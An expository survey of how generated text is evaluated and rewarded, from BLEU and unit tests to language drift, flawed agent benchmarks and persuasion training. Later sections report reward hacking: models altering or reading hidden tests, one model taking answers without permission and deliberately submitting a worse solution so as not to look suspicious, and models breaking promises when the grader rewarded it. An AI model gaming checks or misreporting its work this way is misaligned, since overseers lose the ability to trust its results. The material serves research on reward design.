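| `return list(map(lambda n: n + 1, l))` | 0 | yes |

Programmers check code with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex model on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems they wrote, with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. They also used BLEU to score every program Codex wrote against a reference solution. In the four randomly chosen problems they plotted, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. Incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones, and they concluded that optimising BLEU is not equivalent to optimising correctness.

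BLEU can also rank whole models wrongly. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, tested models on problems from programming websites. They used each program's highest BLEU score against any human solution they had, which should have reduced the penalty for an unusual approach. The table compares a small version of GPT-2 with the much larger GPT-Neo.

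| Difficulty | BLEU, GPT-2 | BLEU, GPT-Neo | Solved, GPT-2 | Solved, GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 26.8 | 27.1 | 1.00% | 3.90% |
| Interview | 29.7 | 29.1 | 0.33% | 0.57% |
| Competition | 30.2 | 29.3 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-Neo solved more problems than GPT-2, but GPT-2 had the higher BLEU score at two of the three difficulty levels. As the problems got harder, both models solved fewer of them, yet their BLEU scores rose. Nearly all the programs were wrong, so these are mostly comparisons between incorrect programs.

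Overlap scores do not always rise with difficulty. *PROBE* (2026) used CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also compares program structure and data flow. CodeBLEU scores fell as problems got harder, and the component that counts matching word sequences dropped from 0.27 on the easiest problems to 0.07 on the hardest. Overlap can therefore fall with difficulty, as expected, even though it is a poor way to tell whether a particular program works.

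### Training on unit tests

Unit tests can serve as a training reward as well as an evaluation metric. The reward is usually 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 otherwise.

*Tulu 3* introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on checks of this kind, including checks of mathematical answers. RLVR uses the same procedure as training on human preferences, except that a checking program replaces the learned reward model. In *Tulu 3*, it improved results on school-level mathematics without reducing performance on other tasks. When a system repairs existing software, the checker typically runs a test that failed before the repair and should now pass, as *SWE-RM* (2025) describes.

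*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) points out that this reward is reliable only if the tests are complete and their expected outputs are correct. With few tests, wrong programs can pass by luck. Hendrycks and colleagues checked 12 GPT-Neo programs that had passed both tests for their problem and found that 8 were wrong. Training can also teach a model to cheat on the tests.

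Even with good tests, a pass/fail reward may give a model little to learn from. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared a unit-test reward with several rewards that don't run the program. They trained two diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly filling in and revising a whole text instead of adding one word at a time. A similarity reward compared the program's short token sequences and structure with those of a reference solution. Another reward used a static checker to look for likely defects, such as undefined names. A format reward required only that the output contain some code.

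The table shows the percentage of problems for which all three of a model's attempts passed the tests. LiveCodeBench is a harder set of problems than HumanEval.

| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |
| Static checker | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
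| Format | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |

There is little sign that resemblance to the reference taught the models to program. The similarity reward beat the unit tests in three of the four columns, but the format reward did nearly as well, although it contains no information about whether a program is correct. On LiveCodeBench, the format reward beat the similarity reward for both models.

A more likely explanation is that the models had too few successes to learn much from the unit-test reward. They trained on hard problems, and DiffuCoder's unit-test reward stayed close to zero throughout a run with ten attempts per problem.

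References can also be useful as hints during training. Ouyang and colleagues showed DiffuCoder part of the reference solution and had it complete the rest. When they revealed the first half, the unit-test reward produced a HumanEval score of 68.9, up from 53.9 and slightly above the static checker's 67.1. The model received no hints when tested. As in the geography experiment, combining the reference with the task worked better than using the task alone. The hints made success achievable during training, while success was still measured by the unit tests.

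For large software projects, references are also easier to obtain than working tests. Running the tests may require a separate installation of each project, whereas public repositories contain millions of human-written changes. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used such changes to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 to fix reported bugs. The model received −1 for a badly formatted answer and otherwise a score from 0 to 1 for how similar its change was to the human one. Training did not involve running any code.

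The resulting system fixed 41.0% of the 500 bugs and other issues in SWE-bench Verified, as judged by tests. Wei and colleagues report that this was the best result at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. So training on text similarity can produce a lot of working code. This reward probably works better for bug fixes than for whole programs, because a fix has to go in a particular place and fit the surrounding code, which leaves fewer ways to write it.

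However, the 41.0% result depended partly on sampling and testing, because the system generated 500 changes for each problem and used test runs to help choose the one to submit. The experiment also had no version rewarded for passing unit tests, so it doesn't show that similarity is as good a reward where tests are available.

Later work found limits to rewarding text similarity. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained models to repair code using either a reward for matching the wording of the human change or a reward for matching its meaning, as judged by a language model. The meaning-based reward worked better. Wording scores below 0.5 were an unreliable training signal, perhaps because a low score can mean either that the change is wrong or that it is correct but different from the human one.

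Some texts about code have no obvious test. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends running code when a test can check its behaviour and using similarity to a reference for written descriptions of code. *ASTOR* (2026) uses both kinds of reward in one system. It rewards programs for the share of tests they pass, and commit messages, the short notes that explain a change to other programmers, for their average score on BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, a related metric. The survey recommends similarity because researchers already evaluate descriptions by comparing them with references. That makes similarity convenient, but it doesn't show that descriptions similar to a reference help programmers.

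### Text that someone has to act on

An obvious way to test directions through a building is to see whether a person who follows them arrives. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, where 37 people made 11,886 attempts to follow written directions through virtual buildings made from panoramic photographs.

The directions came from people, from two neural networks (Speaker-Follower and EnvDrop), and from a program that filled in templates. The researchers also damaged the human directions by swapping direction words such as "left" and "right", by swapping objects and places, or by removing, repeating or reordering steps. The table gives the results for the 340 routes on which they tested all the versions.

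| Directions | Arrived | Rated quality, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.1% | 4.25 |
| Human, steps changed | 62.6% | 3.85 |
| Human, directions swapped | 58.9% | 3.67 |
| Human, objects swapped | 51.3% | 3.33 |
| EnvDrop | 47.7% | 3.83 |
| Templates | 43.6% | 3.48 |
| Speaker-Follower | 42.3% | 3.64 |

People reached the goal less often with the networks' directions than with human directions that the researchers had deliberately spoiled. Ratings only partly reflected this. People rated EnvDrop's directions higher than the human ones with swapped objects, yet fewer of them reached the goal with EnvDrop's. As at eBay, ratings and task success gave different results.

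In a study by Zhao and colleagues, BLEU did not predict whether people following directions would arrive, either for sets of directions or for single ones. Across the nine sets, they estimated BLEU's rank correlation with arrival at between −0.22 and 0.39, which is consistent with no relationship. For single directions, the range was −0.04 to 0.00. Swapping "left" and "right" changes very few words, so it lowers BLEU only slightly but can send someone the wrong way.

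They also had computer agents try to follow the directions and used the agents' success as a score. For single directions, the average result of three agents had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.24 with whether people arrived, which is weak but better than any of the overlap metrics. The agents did not reliably rank the nine sets of directions, some of which differed in style from anything they had trained on. SPICE, a metric that compares the objects and relations mentioned in two texts, ranked the sets best. Nobody trained a system on these scores, so the results are evidence only about measurement. *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) still reports BLEU, alongside the success of agents trained on its directions.

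Image captioning provides a comparison that does involve training. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (Luo, Price and colleagues, 2018) started with a system trained on CIDEr, an overlap metric that gives more weight to rare phrases. The system gave two quite different photographs of aeroplanes the same caption, "a large airplane is flying in the sky". Such a caption is safe because it shares words with many human captions, but it doesn't tell a listener which photograph it describes.

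Luo and colleagues added a network that plays the listener by scoring how well a caption *c* fits an image *I*. The new reward was

$$R = \text{CIDEr}(c) - \lambda L(c,I)$$

where λ sets the weight of the listening task. The penalty *L* has two parts. One applies when another image in the batch fits the caption nearly as well as the right image, or better:

$$\max_{I'}\,\big[\,0.2 + s(I',c) - s(I,c)\,\big]_+$$

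Here *s* is the listener's score, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. If the right image scores 0.6 and the closest rival image scores 0.55, the penalty is 0.15. A more specific caption that lowers the rival's score to 0.3 removes the penalty. The other part makes the same comparison with rival captions for the right image.

With the combined reward, the system described one plane as taking off from a runway and the other as flying in a cloudy sky. In human evaluation, its captions were much better at distinguishing images, so the gain with a simulated listener carried over to people, unlike the scores of Lewis and colleagues' negotiators. The captions also scored higher on standard overlap metrics, including BLEU.

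The listening task had to be combined with the overlap metric because nothing in the task penalises clumsy language. Luo and colleagues first tried combining the task with likelihood training, but a small weight on the task had little effect, and a larger one suddenly made the captions less fluent. CIDEr worked better, probably because, like the task, it scores the complete caption, and it also rewards wording close to what people write.

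## What goes wrong when only task success is rewarded?

Luo and colleagues kept an overlap metric in their reward because a caption in bad English can still identify the right photograph. The problem gets worse when two programs train together. Suppose a system starts writing "Monday" for Friday, and the calendar program learns to book Friday when it receives "Monday". Every booking still succeeds. Any swap of words that both programs adopt earns the same reward as English, and even a 12-word vocabulary can be reassigned in 12! (about 479 million) ways.

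### Language drift

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) had two networks invent a code. The first network saw an object with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles (64 possible objects). The second had to name two of these attributes, such as colour and shape, after asking two one-symbol questions and receiving two one-symbol answers. Both networks got 1 point if the second network named both attributes correctly and −10 otherwise.

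With 64 symbols each, the networks solved every training case. The answering network mostly ignored the questions and used its two symbols as a serial number for the object. On objects held back from training, the pair named both attributes correctly only 25.6% of the time, because training had not established serial numbers for those objects. Kottur and colleagues then allowed only three question symbols and four answer symbols, and erased the answering network's memory between questions. The networks developed a code in which each question asked about one attribute and each answer gave its value. Success on new objects rose to 74.4%. The code now had some of the structure of language, though its symbols were still meaningless to people.

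Those networks had never learned English, but a model that starts from human text can lose the language it has learned, which researchers call language drift. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured this drift in a translation game. One network translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had learned from translated talks before the game trained them on image captions. The first network's reward was the log probability that the second gave to the correct German caption. This reward did not depend on a human English caption, so BLEU against such a caption could measure the drift.

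| Training on captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second network only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, task reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, plus a language-model reward | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both, plus language-model and image rewards | 24.75 | 28.08 |

The task reward raised the German score by 8 points, but the English score fell by more than half. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first network wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The second network still produced a fluent German sentence about an older man looking at the table, although it gave him a black shirt. One pair of networks began using "punk" to mean a child. The word appeared in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human English version had "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

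*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) repeated the game with a different training method and found a similar trade-off. The German score rose by 11.32 points and the English score fell by 10.2.

Drift can also happen without a second network that learns. In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) used MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 conversations in which people arrange things like train journeys. The system wrote a reply at each turn of a recorded conversation, using placeholders for details such as the train number. A program then checked whether the replies supplied everything the customer asked for.

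Applying this reward to every word raised the success rate from 60.96% to 79.07%, close to the 82.3% for the human replies, but BLEU fell from 18.9 to 1.4. In one example, the reply was little more than a string of placeholders for trains, places and days, several of them repeated. The recorded customer's next message was the same whatever the system wrote, so nobody had to understand the reply. The language had drifted, but the checker was also flawed because it accepted a list of placeholders as an answer.

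The damage is sometimes less severe. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reran word-level reward training in *Modelling Hierarchical Structure Between Dialogue Policy and Natural Language Generator* and scored it with a newer version of the evaluation program. Success reached 86.59% and BLEU was 14.08, so the amount of drift depends heavily on the details of training.

### How to keep the language, and at what cost

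The simplest remedy is to train only one of the two networks. In the translation game, freezing the first network prevented all drift in the English, but the German score was about 2 points lower than when both were trained. Lewis and colleagues froze the listener instead. The speaker then can't redefine words, but it can still exploit the listener's weaknesses, as their negotiators did.

Zhao and colleagues saw this when they repeated the negotiation game over books, hats and balls. After word-level reward training against a fixed simulator, the agent's average score rose from 3.75 to 7.61, but it used only 5 different messages across all the test scenarios, down from 109. It had learned to keep asking for the hat and the ball until the simulator agreed.

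That agent had received one likelihood update on human dialogues for every four reward updates, so this second remedy did not stop it from exploiting the simulator. On MultiWOZ, one likelihood update for every 100 reward updates made the replies readable again but limited the gain in task success.

Adding a language model's score to the reward is another way to keep the text close to human language. In the translation game, this improved the English and raised the German score, perhaps because the second network could already handle ordinary English. But the language model's score reflects only whether a sentence looks like English. With this reward, the first network left out the colour of the old man's jacket and added stray quotation marks. A further reward for matching the photograph restored the colour, but it requires a photograph for every sentence.

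A third remedy, already common in training on human feedback, is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The reward for an output *y* becomes

$$R(y) = r(y) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities that maximise the average of this reward are

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

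Two outputs with equal rewards therefore keep the same odds relative to each other as in the starting model. If a plain sentence and a string of placeholders both succeed, and the starting model was a million times more likely to write the sentence, the trained model should still be a million times more likely to write it.

The KL penalty, weighted by β, also keeps useful but unusual outputs rare. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of success by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that starts with a 1% success rate can reach 99.6%, but one that succeeds once in a million attempts can reach only about 2%. A smaller β would allow a larger improvement, but would also make a strange wording more likely to dominate if it succeeds slightly more often.

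The fourth remedy is to reward the choice of what to do instead of the choice of words. Zhao and colleagues divided their system into two parts. The first chooses a code made of ten symbols, each with 20 possible values, and the second turns the code into a sentence. Both parts learn from human conversations, but reward training then changes only the first. Nobody assigns meanings to the codes in advance, but a code might come to mean "offer a train and ask whether to book it".

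On MultiWOZ, this raised success from 57.36% to 79.2%, as high as word-level training reached, while BLEU fell only from 19.1 to 12.8. In the negotiation game, the agent scored 7.27 points, slightly less than the word-level agent, but its number of different messages rose from 58 to 202. However, the second part can't learn new wording from the reward. Some of the fall in BLEU may be harmless, since a reply that gives more information than the human one matches it less closely.

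Wang and colleagues used the reward to train both parts, but updated them alternately. With success as the only reward, their system's success rate rose from 62.0% to 84.2%, while its BLEU score fell from 19.10 to 18.51. Adding a language model's score to the reward made almost no difference. Updating both parts at once gave only 73.5% success, even with the language model's score included. Whether the parts are updated alternately or together can therefore matter more than an extra term in the reward.

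Nearly all these remedies depend on human text. The frozen partner, the language model, the starting model and the part that turns codes into sentences all learned from it. Likelihood training taught these systems to write normally, and the remedies mostly stop reward training from undoing that.

### Checkers that pass the wrong thing

The string of placeholders passed because its checker looked only for certain items. Checks on a company's records have similar gaps, though they seem much harder to fool. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that did nothing passed 6% of τ-bench's retail tasks and 38% of its airline tasks, where it outscored an agent based on GPT-4o.

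In these tasks, the customer asks for something the company's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, but the database also stays unchanged if the agent never looks up the ticket or answers the customer. The checker therefore can't distinguish a good refusal from silence, even though it tests for the correct result. In a few other tasks, the checker searches the agent's messages for specific text, so an agent could pass by sending the customer the whole database.

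These faults affect training as well as measurement. The MUA-RL models described earlier were trained on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, so they could presumably have earned some rewards by doing nothing.

Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular tests of AI agents. In seven, the check did not reliably show whether the agent had completed the task, and in seven the task had a flaw, such as a shortcut. One programming test let agents overwrite the files used to grade them, so an agent could score 100% without solving anything. Another ran programs on too narrow a range of inputs and overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues also cite an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs used to test SWE-RL, which found that incorrect repairs could pass the tests for 5.2% of the tasks.

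A fault that affects few attempts can still have a large effect on training. Suppose a model attempts a problem honestly 95% of the time and succeeds in 10% of those attempts. The other 5% of the time, it uses a cheat that always passes. Honest attempts produce about two-thirds of its successes. But if each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.145. An honest attempt earns 0.045 less than that on average, and a cheat earns 0.855 more, so policy gradient training makes cheating more common.

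If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, a cheat would earn only 0.095 more than average, and the pressure to cheat would be one-ninth as strong. A faulty checker therefore does the most harm on hard problems, which are also where developers most want the model to improve.

There is good evidence that recent models exploit such faults. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes several cases. In June 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model had, for example, extracted information about a task's hidden tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained two models on programming problems, rewarding them for passing unit tests, and both learned to alter the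 tests.

In another case, an Anthropic model obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Looking for implausibly high scores would not have caught the model.

The direct remedy is a better checker, and Zhu and colleagues offer a checklist for building one. Developers should keep the answers out of the agent's reach, confirm that the agent hasn't changed anything it had no reason to change, and test a wide range of inputs. They should also run a simple baseline. For τ-bench, this could have been the agent that does nothing. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. One of the benchmark's checks had looked for a trace of an attack in a log, whether or not the attack had worked.

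This takes expert time for every kind of task, and checkers also need maintenance. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 web-browser tasks stopped working properly because websites had changed. That lowered one leading agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points. In training, agents would get no reward for tasks they had done correctly if the checker had a fault like this.

### Success at someone else's expense

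A system can also succeed by doing something harmful, even when the checker works as intended. Lewis and colleagues' negotiators, for example, feigned interest in worthless items. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied this problem where companies and politicians have a strong incentive to use such training. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories.

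For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities each chose the one they preferred. The model then trained on the majority's choice. In a second version, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful, but the reward depended only on the audience's choice.

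The table shows the results of text feedback for false or misleading claims. GPT-4o identified these claims by comparing each message with its source, and human evaluators checked its accuracy.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | False or misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
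| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, which rose in both models. Across all measures, harmful content increased in nine of ten cases. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate.

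The size of the effect varies a lot. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 14.0% in relative terms, but that is only about three extra pitches across 1,024 products, which could easily be chance. Qwen's false social media posts nearly tripled, from about 17 to 49, which is much less likely to be chance. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with the 14.0% rise in deception, but those figures come from different training methods. Its election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

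The gain in persuasion carried over to people in the one case El and Zou tested. In 925 comparisons of Llama's sales pitches, people preferred the trained version 56.2% of the time. This doesn't show that false claims won them over, since the trained pitches may also have been better written. In one example, the trained model said a watch case was made of soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. A concrete detail like this may attract buyers whether or not it is true, and the simulated customers could not check it, so training may reward invented details along with real ones.

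One remedy is to penalise false statements separately, which requires a second checker with access to the facts. Another is to measure success later, for example by rewarding only sales that customers don't return. A false claim about the material would then earn less reward, but the feedback would take weeks. El and Zou cite Kaczér and colleagues, who studied a related problem in which training on narrow harmful data causes wider misbehaviour. Penalising the model for moving away from the starting model reduced the misbehaviour but also lowered performance. El and Zou call for stronger governance and for incentives that make developers bear the social costs.

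### Learning to side with the grader

A model might do a task because the user wants it done or because it expects a reward. The two motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader, the automatic process that scores the model's output, rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues separated the motives by changing what a model believed about its grader.

They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another, while the second copy learned the reverse. If *f* is the first style and *R* is how often a copy uses it, the gap is

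$$R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{users do not}) - R(\text{users prefer } f,\ \text{grader does not})$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to give the grader and the users conflicting preferences because a model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably infer that users shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The average rose whether the documents described a conflict between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the gap changed much less.

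In the next test, which had more at stake, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents claimed | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

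The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late model broke its promise about 87% of the time both before reading any documents and after reading the first set, so the first set did not make it less honest. The second set made it much more honest, even though those documents also claimed that the leadership wanted the task finished. The model's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

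Training that rewarded cheating strengthened the tendency to favour the grader. For one style of code, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version Redwood had trained to alter tests. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They describe intermediate models, not the product OpenAI released. The documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Even so, the growing gap is hard to explain as a fixed bias in the documents, because they were the same at every stage.

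This problem has no established remedy. Punishing a model for breaking promises might only teach it that the grader now checks promises. In another method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it does not also teach the model to disobey. Højmark and colleagues say this helps in part but can still have unwanted effects in other situations. They suggest measuring the gap during training, because a sudden rise could warn developers that the grader is rewarding something unintended.

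### Incomplete rewards or task rewards as such?

Most of these failures seem to result from incomplete rewards. The negotiators' reward left out honesty towards the partner, and τ-bench's checks left out whether the agent had dealt with the customer. In each case, the missing part can be identified and added. This can work without a trade-off. In the translation game, a reward for normal English improved both the English and the German. On this view, task success is a sound basis for a reward, but the reward also has to cover what task success leaves out.

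Even with perfect grading, rewarding completed tasks may not be enough, because a reward can only affect behaviour that occurs in training. If a model has learned to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, a perfect grader will give it full marks, and training will not distinguish it from a model that has learned to help the user. The difference would appear only later, when there is no grader or the model predicts that the grader will reward something else. More tasks and better checks would not remove this difference.

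In principle, the second argument applies to any reward, including BLEU and learned metrics, because a model could learn to aim for high scores on those too. Task rewards may make this behavior easier to learn, since programming tasks often contain clear signs of what the checker will test.

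## For which texts does completing a task capture what people value?

To fill the gaps in a task-success reward, designers have to know what else people want from the text. Researchers working on telephone dialogue systems faced this problem in the 1990s, because a caller could get the right train time and still dislike the call. They asked callers how satisfied they were and worked out which features of a call predicted their satisfaction.

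### Predicting satisfaction from success and cost

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, defined a system's performance as its success at the task minus the costs of the conversation:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\, N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\, N(c_i)$$

Here κ measures success as the share of details (such as the departure city) that the system got right, corrected for guessing. If the system gets 80% right and guessing would get 8% right, κ is (0.80 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08), or about 0.78. Each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances used to repair misunderstandings. The function *N* expresses each quantity in standard deviations above or below its average, which makes the weights comparable.

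PARADISE's formula resembles the dialogue reward that gives a bonus for success and subtracts a penalty for each turn. But designers choose that bonus and penalty, while PARADISE uses regression to find the weights that best predict callers' satisfaction ratings.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with 16 invented users of two train timetable services. One service confirmed each detail with a separate question, and the other included the confirmation in its next question. The first had higher average task success (κ), 0.83 against 0.66, but its users needed an average of 27 repair utterances instead of 10. Regression gave success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so the less successful service scored higher overall. The two factors explained 92% of the variation in satisfaction, but the data were invented, so this figure is not evidence about real callers.

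With real people, the formula explained much less. Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, applied it to a weather information service in two experiments with 76 and 68 users. The best formulas explained 44% and 18% of the variation in satisfaction, or 58% and 26% without outliers. In the first experiment, users were mainly dissatisfied when the service told them it had no data for their request. In the second, they were less satisfied when it often checked details or took a long time, and somewhat more satisfied when κ was higher.

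A human listener did the speech recognition in both experiments, so κ averaged 0.94 and 0.98, too close to its maximum to explain much of the variation in satisfaction. The results therefore don't show that users care little about success. They suggest that once nearly every conversation succeeds, satisfaction depends on other things, and a reward that counts only success would stop improving it.

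The weights also don't transfer reliably. *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* found that no factor predicted satisfaction with how the service managed the conversation in both experiments. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that when researchers fitted a formula to one service and applied it to others, it worked much better for some than for others. Walker and colleagues also acknowledged that a slow local train and an express receive the same κ score.

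### Satisfaction, custom and usefulness

People can like a text that doesn't help them, so satisfaction is also an incomplete target. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) analysed 90 usability tests. Correlations among standard usability measures were 0.44 to 0.60 when the measures included satisfaction with each task, but only 0.16 to 0.24 when they instead included satisfaction with the whole test. The link can be weaker still for texts. Star ratings on eBay hardly reflected translation quality, and people gave good ratings to some walking directions but got lost following them.

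Custom is an equally poor guide to which format helps people make decisions. Intensive care units for newborn babies usually plot measurements such as blood pressure over time. In *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, Law, Freer and colleagues (2005) gave 40 doctors and nurses medical scenarios with either graphs or summaries written by experts, and the staff made better decisions with the summaries. The Psychologist describes a later experiment in Edinburgh in which 35 doctors and nurses saw real data from 24 babies as graphs, expert summaries or computer-written summaries. The summaries reported the important information without interpreting it.

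Decisions like these are close to what a hospital wants from a summary, but using them as a reward takes a lot of work. Someone with medical knowledge has to determine which actions were appropriate for each baby, and busy staff have to read every version.

Similarity to human writing is much easier to measure, but Belz and Gatt (2008), in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation*, found that it didn't predict usefulness. They compared 15 systems that choose which features to mention when describing one object or person among several. People read each description and clicked on the picture they thought it described. Across the systems, BLEU had a correlation of 0.04 with the time people took to find the right picture. The system with the highest BLEU score (0.521) was the slowest for readers, at 2.19 seconds, and the one with the lowest score (0.166)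 was almost as slow, at 2.18 seconds.

With only 15 systems, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible. BLEU's correlation with readers' error rates was −0.08, but this is less informative because the systems' error rates did not differ significantly. Reading times did differ, but people took longer to read texts from systems that scored better on a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rare word sequences.

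Asking people to rate such descriptions may not be enough. In an earlier study, ratings did not separate the best neural systems from a simple set of rules. Chen, Same and van Deemter (2024) argue in *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation* that relying on ratings could be the reason.

### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

Task success seems to capture what people value better for computer code than for other texts, but most professional code becomes part of a larger project that other people have to read and change. The maintainers who decide which changes to accept consider more than whether the code passes its tests.

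METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project's own tests on 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's changes in detail and judged that none could go into the project without further work.

Four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each passing change acceptable. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so the agent's work was still useful. The sample is very small, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

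In METR's larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so some rejections reflect strictness or inconsistency rather than bad code.

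To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after adjustment, acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points lower than test scores. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke different parts of the software or failed to fix the problem.

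METR's experiment shows that a test-based reward would have given the maximum score to many changes that maintainers would send back. It doesn't show that training on tests made the code worse, because METR compared finished systems, not the same system before and after such training. The models may still be able to write acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

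Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. Such tests share some of the faults of a reference text. This was a minor problem in METR's sample, where maintainers checked 27 problems and found only one for which the tests had rejected a valid change.

Acceptance by maintainers is also a proxy. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the software slower. Reviewers may also react to who wrote the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of reviewers, 79.5% said they would probably accept additional tests written by a person without asking for an explanation if the automated checks passed, compared with 61.5% for tests written by AI. This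 bias can't explain METR's result, because its maintainers did not know which changes came from AI.

### Sorting texts by what success leaves out

How well a success reward works depends on whether the text has a definite goal, whether it is practical to check that the goal was reached, and how much else people value in the text. The table applies these criteria to six kinds of text.

| Text | Goal | Possible check | What the check leaves out |
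|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | The right records | Run it and compare the answer | Little, apart from speed and clarity |
| Booking conversation | The right booking | Inspect the records | Courtesy and the customer's time |
| Negotiation | A good deal | Add up the points | Honesty and the other side's interests |
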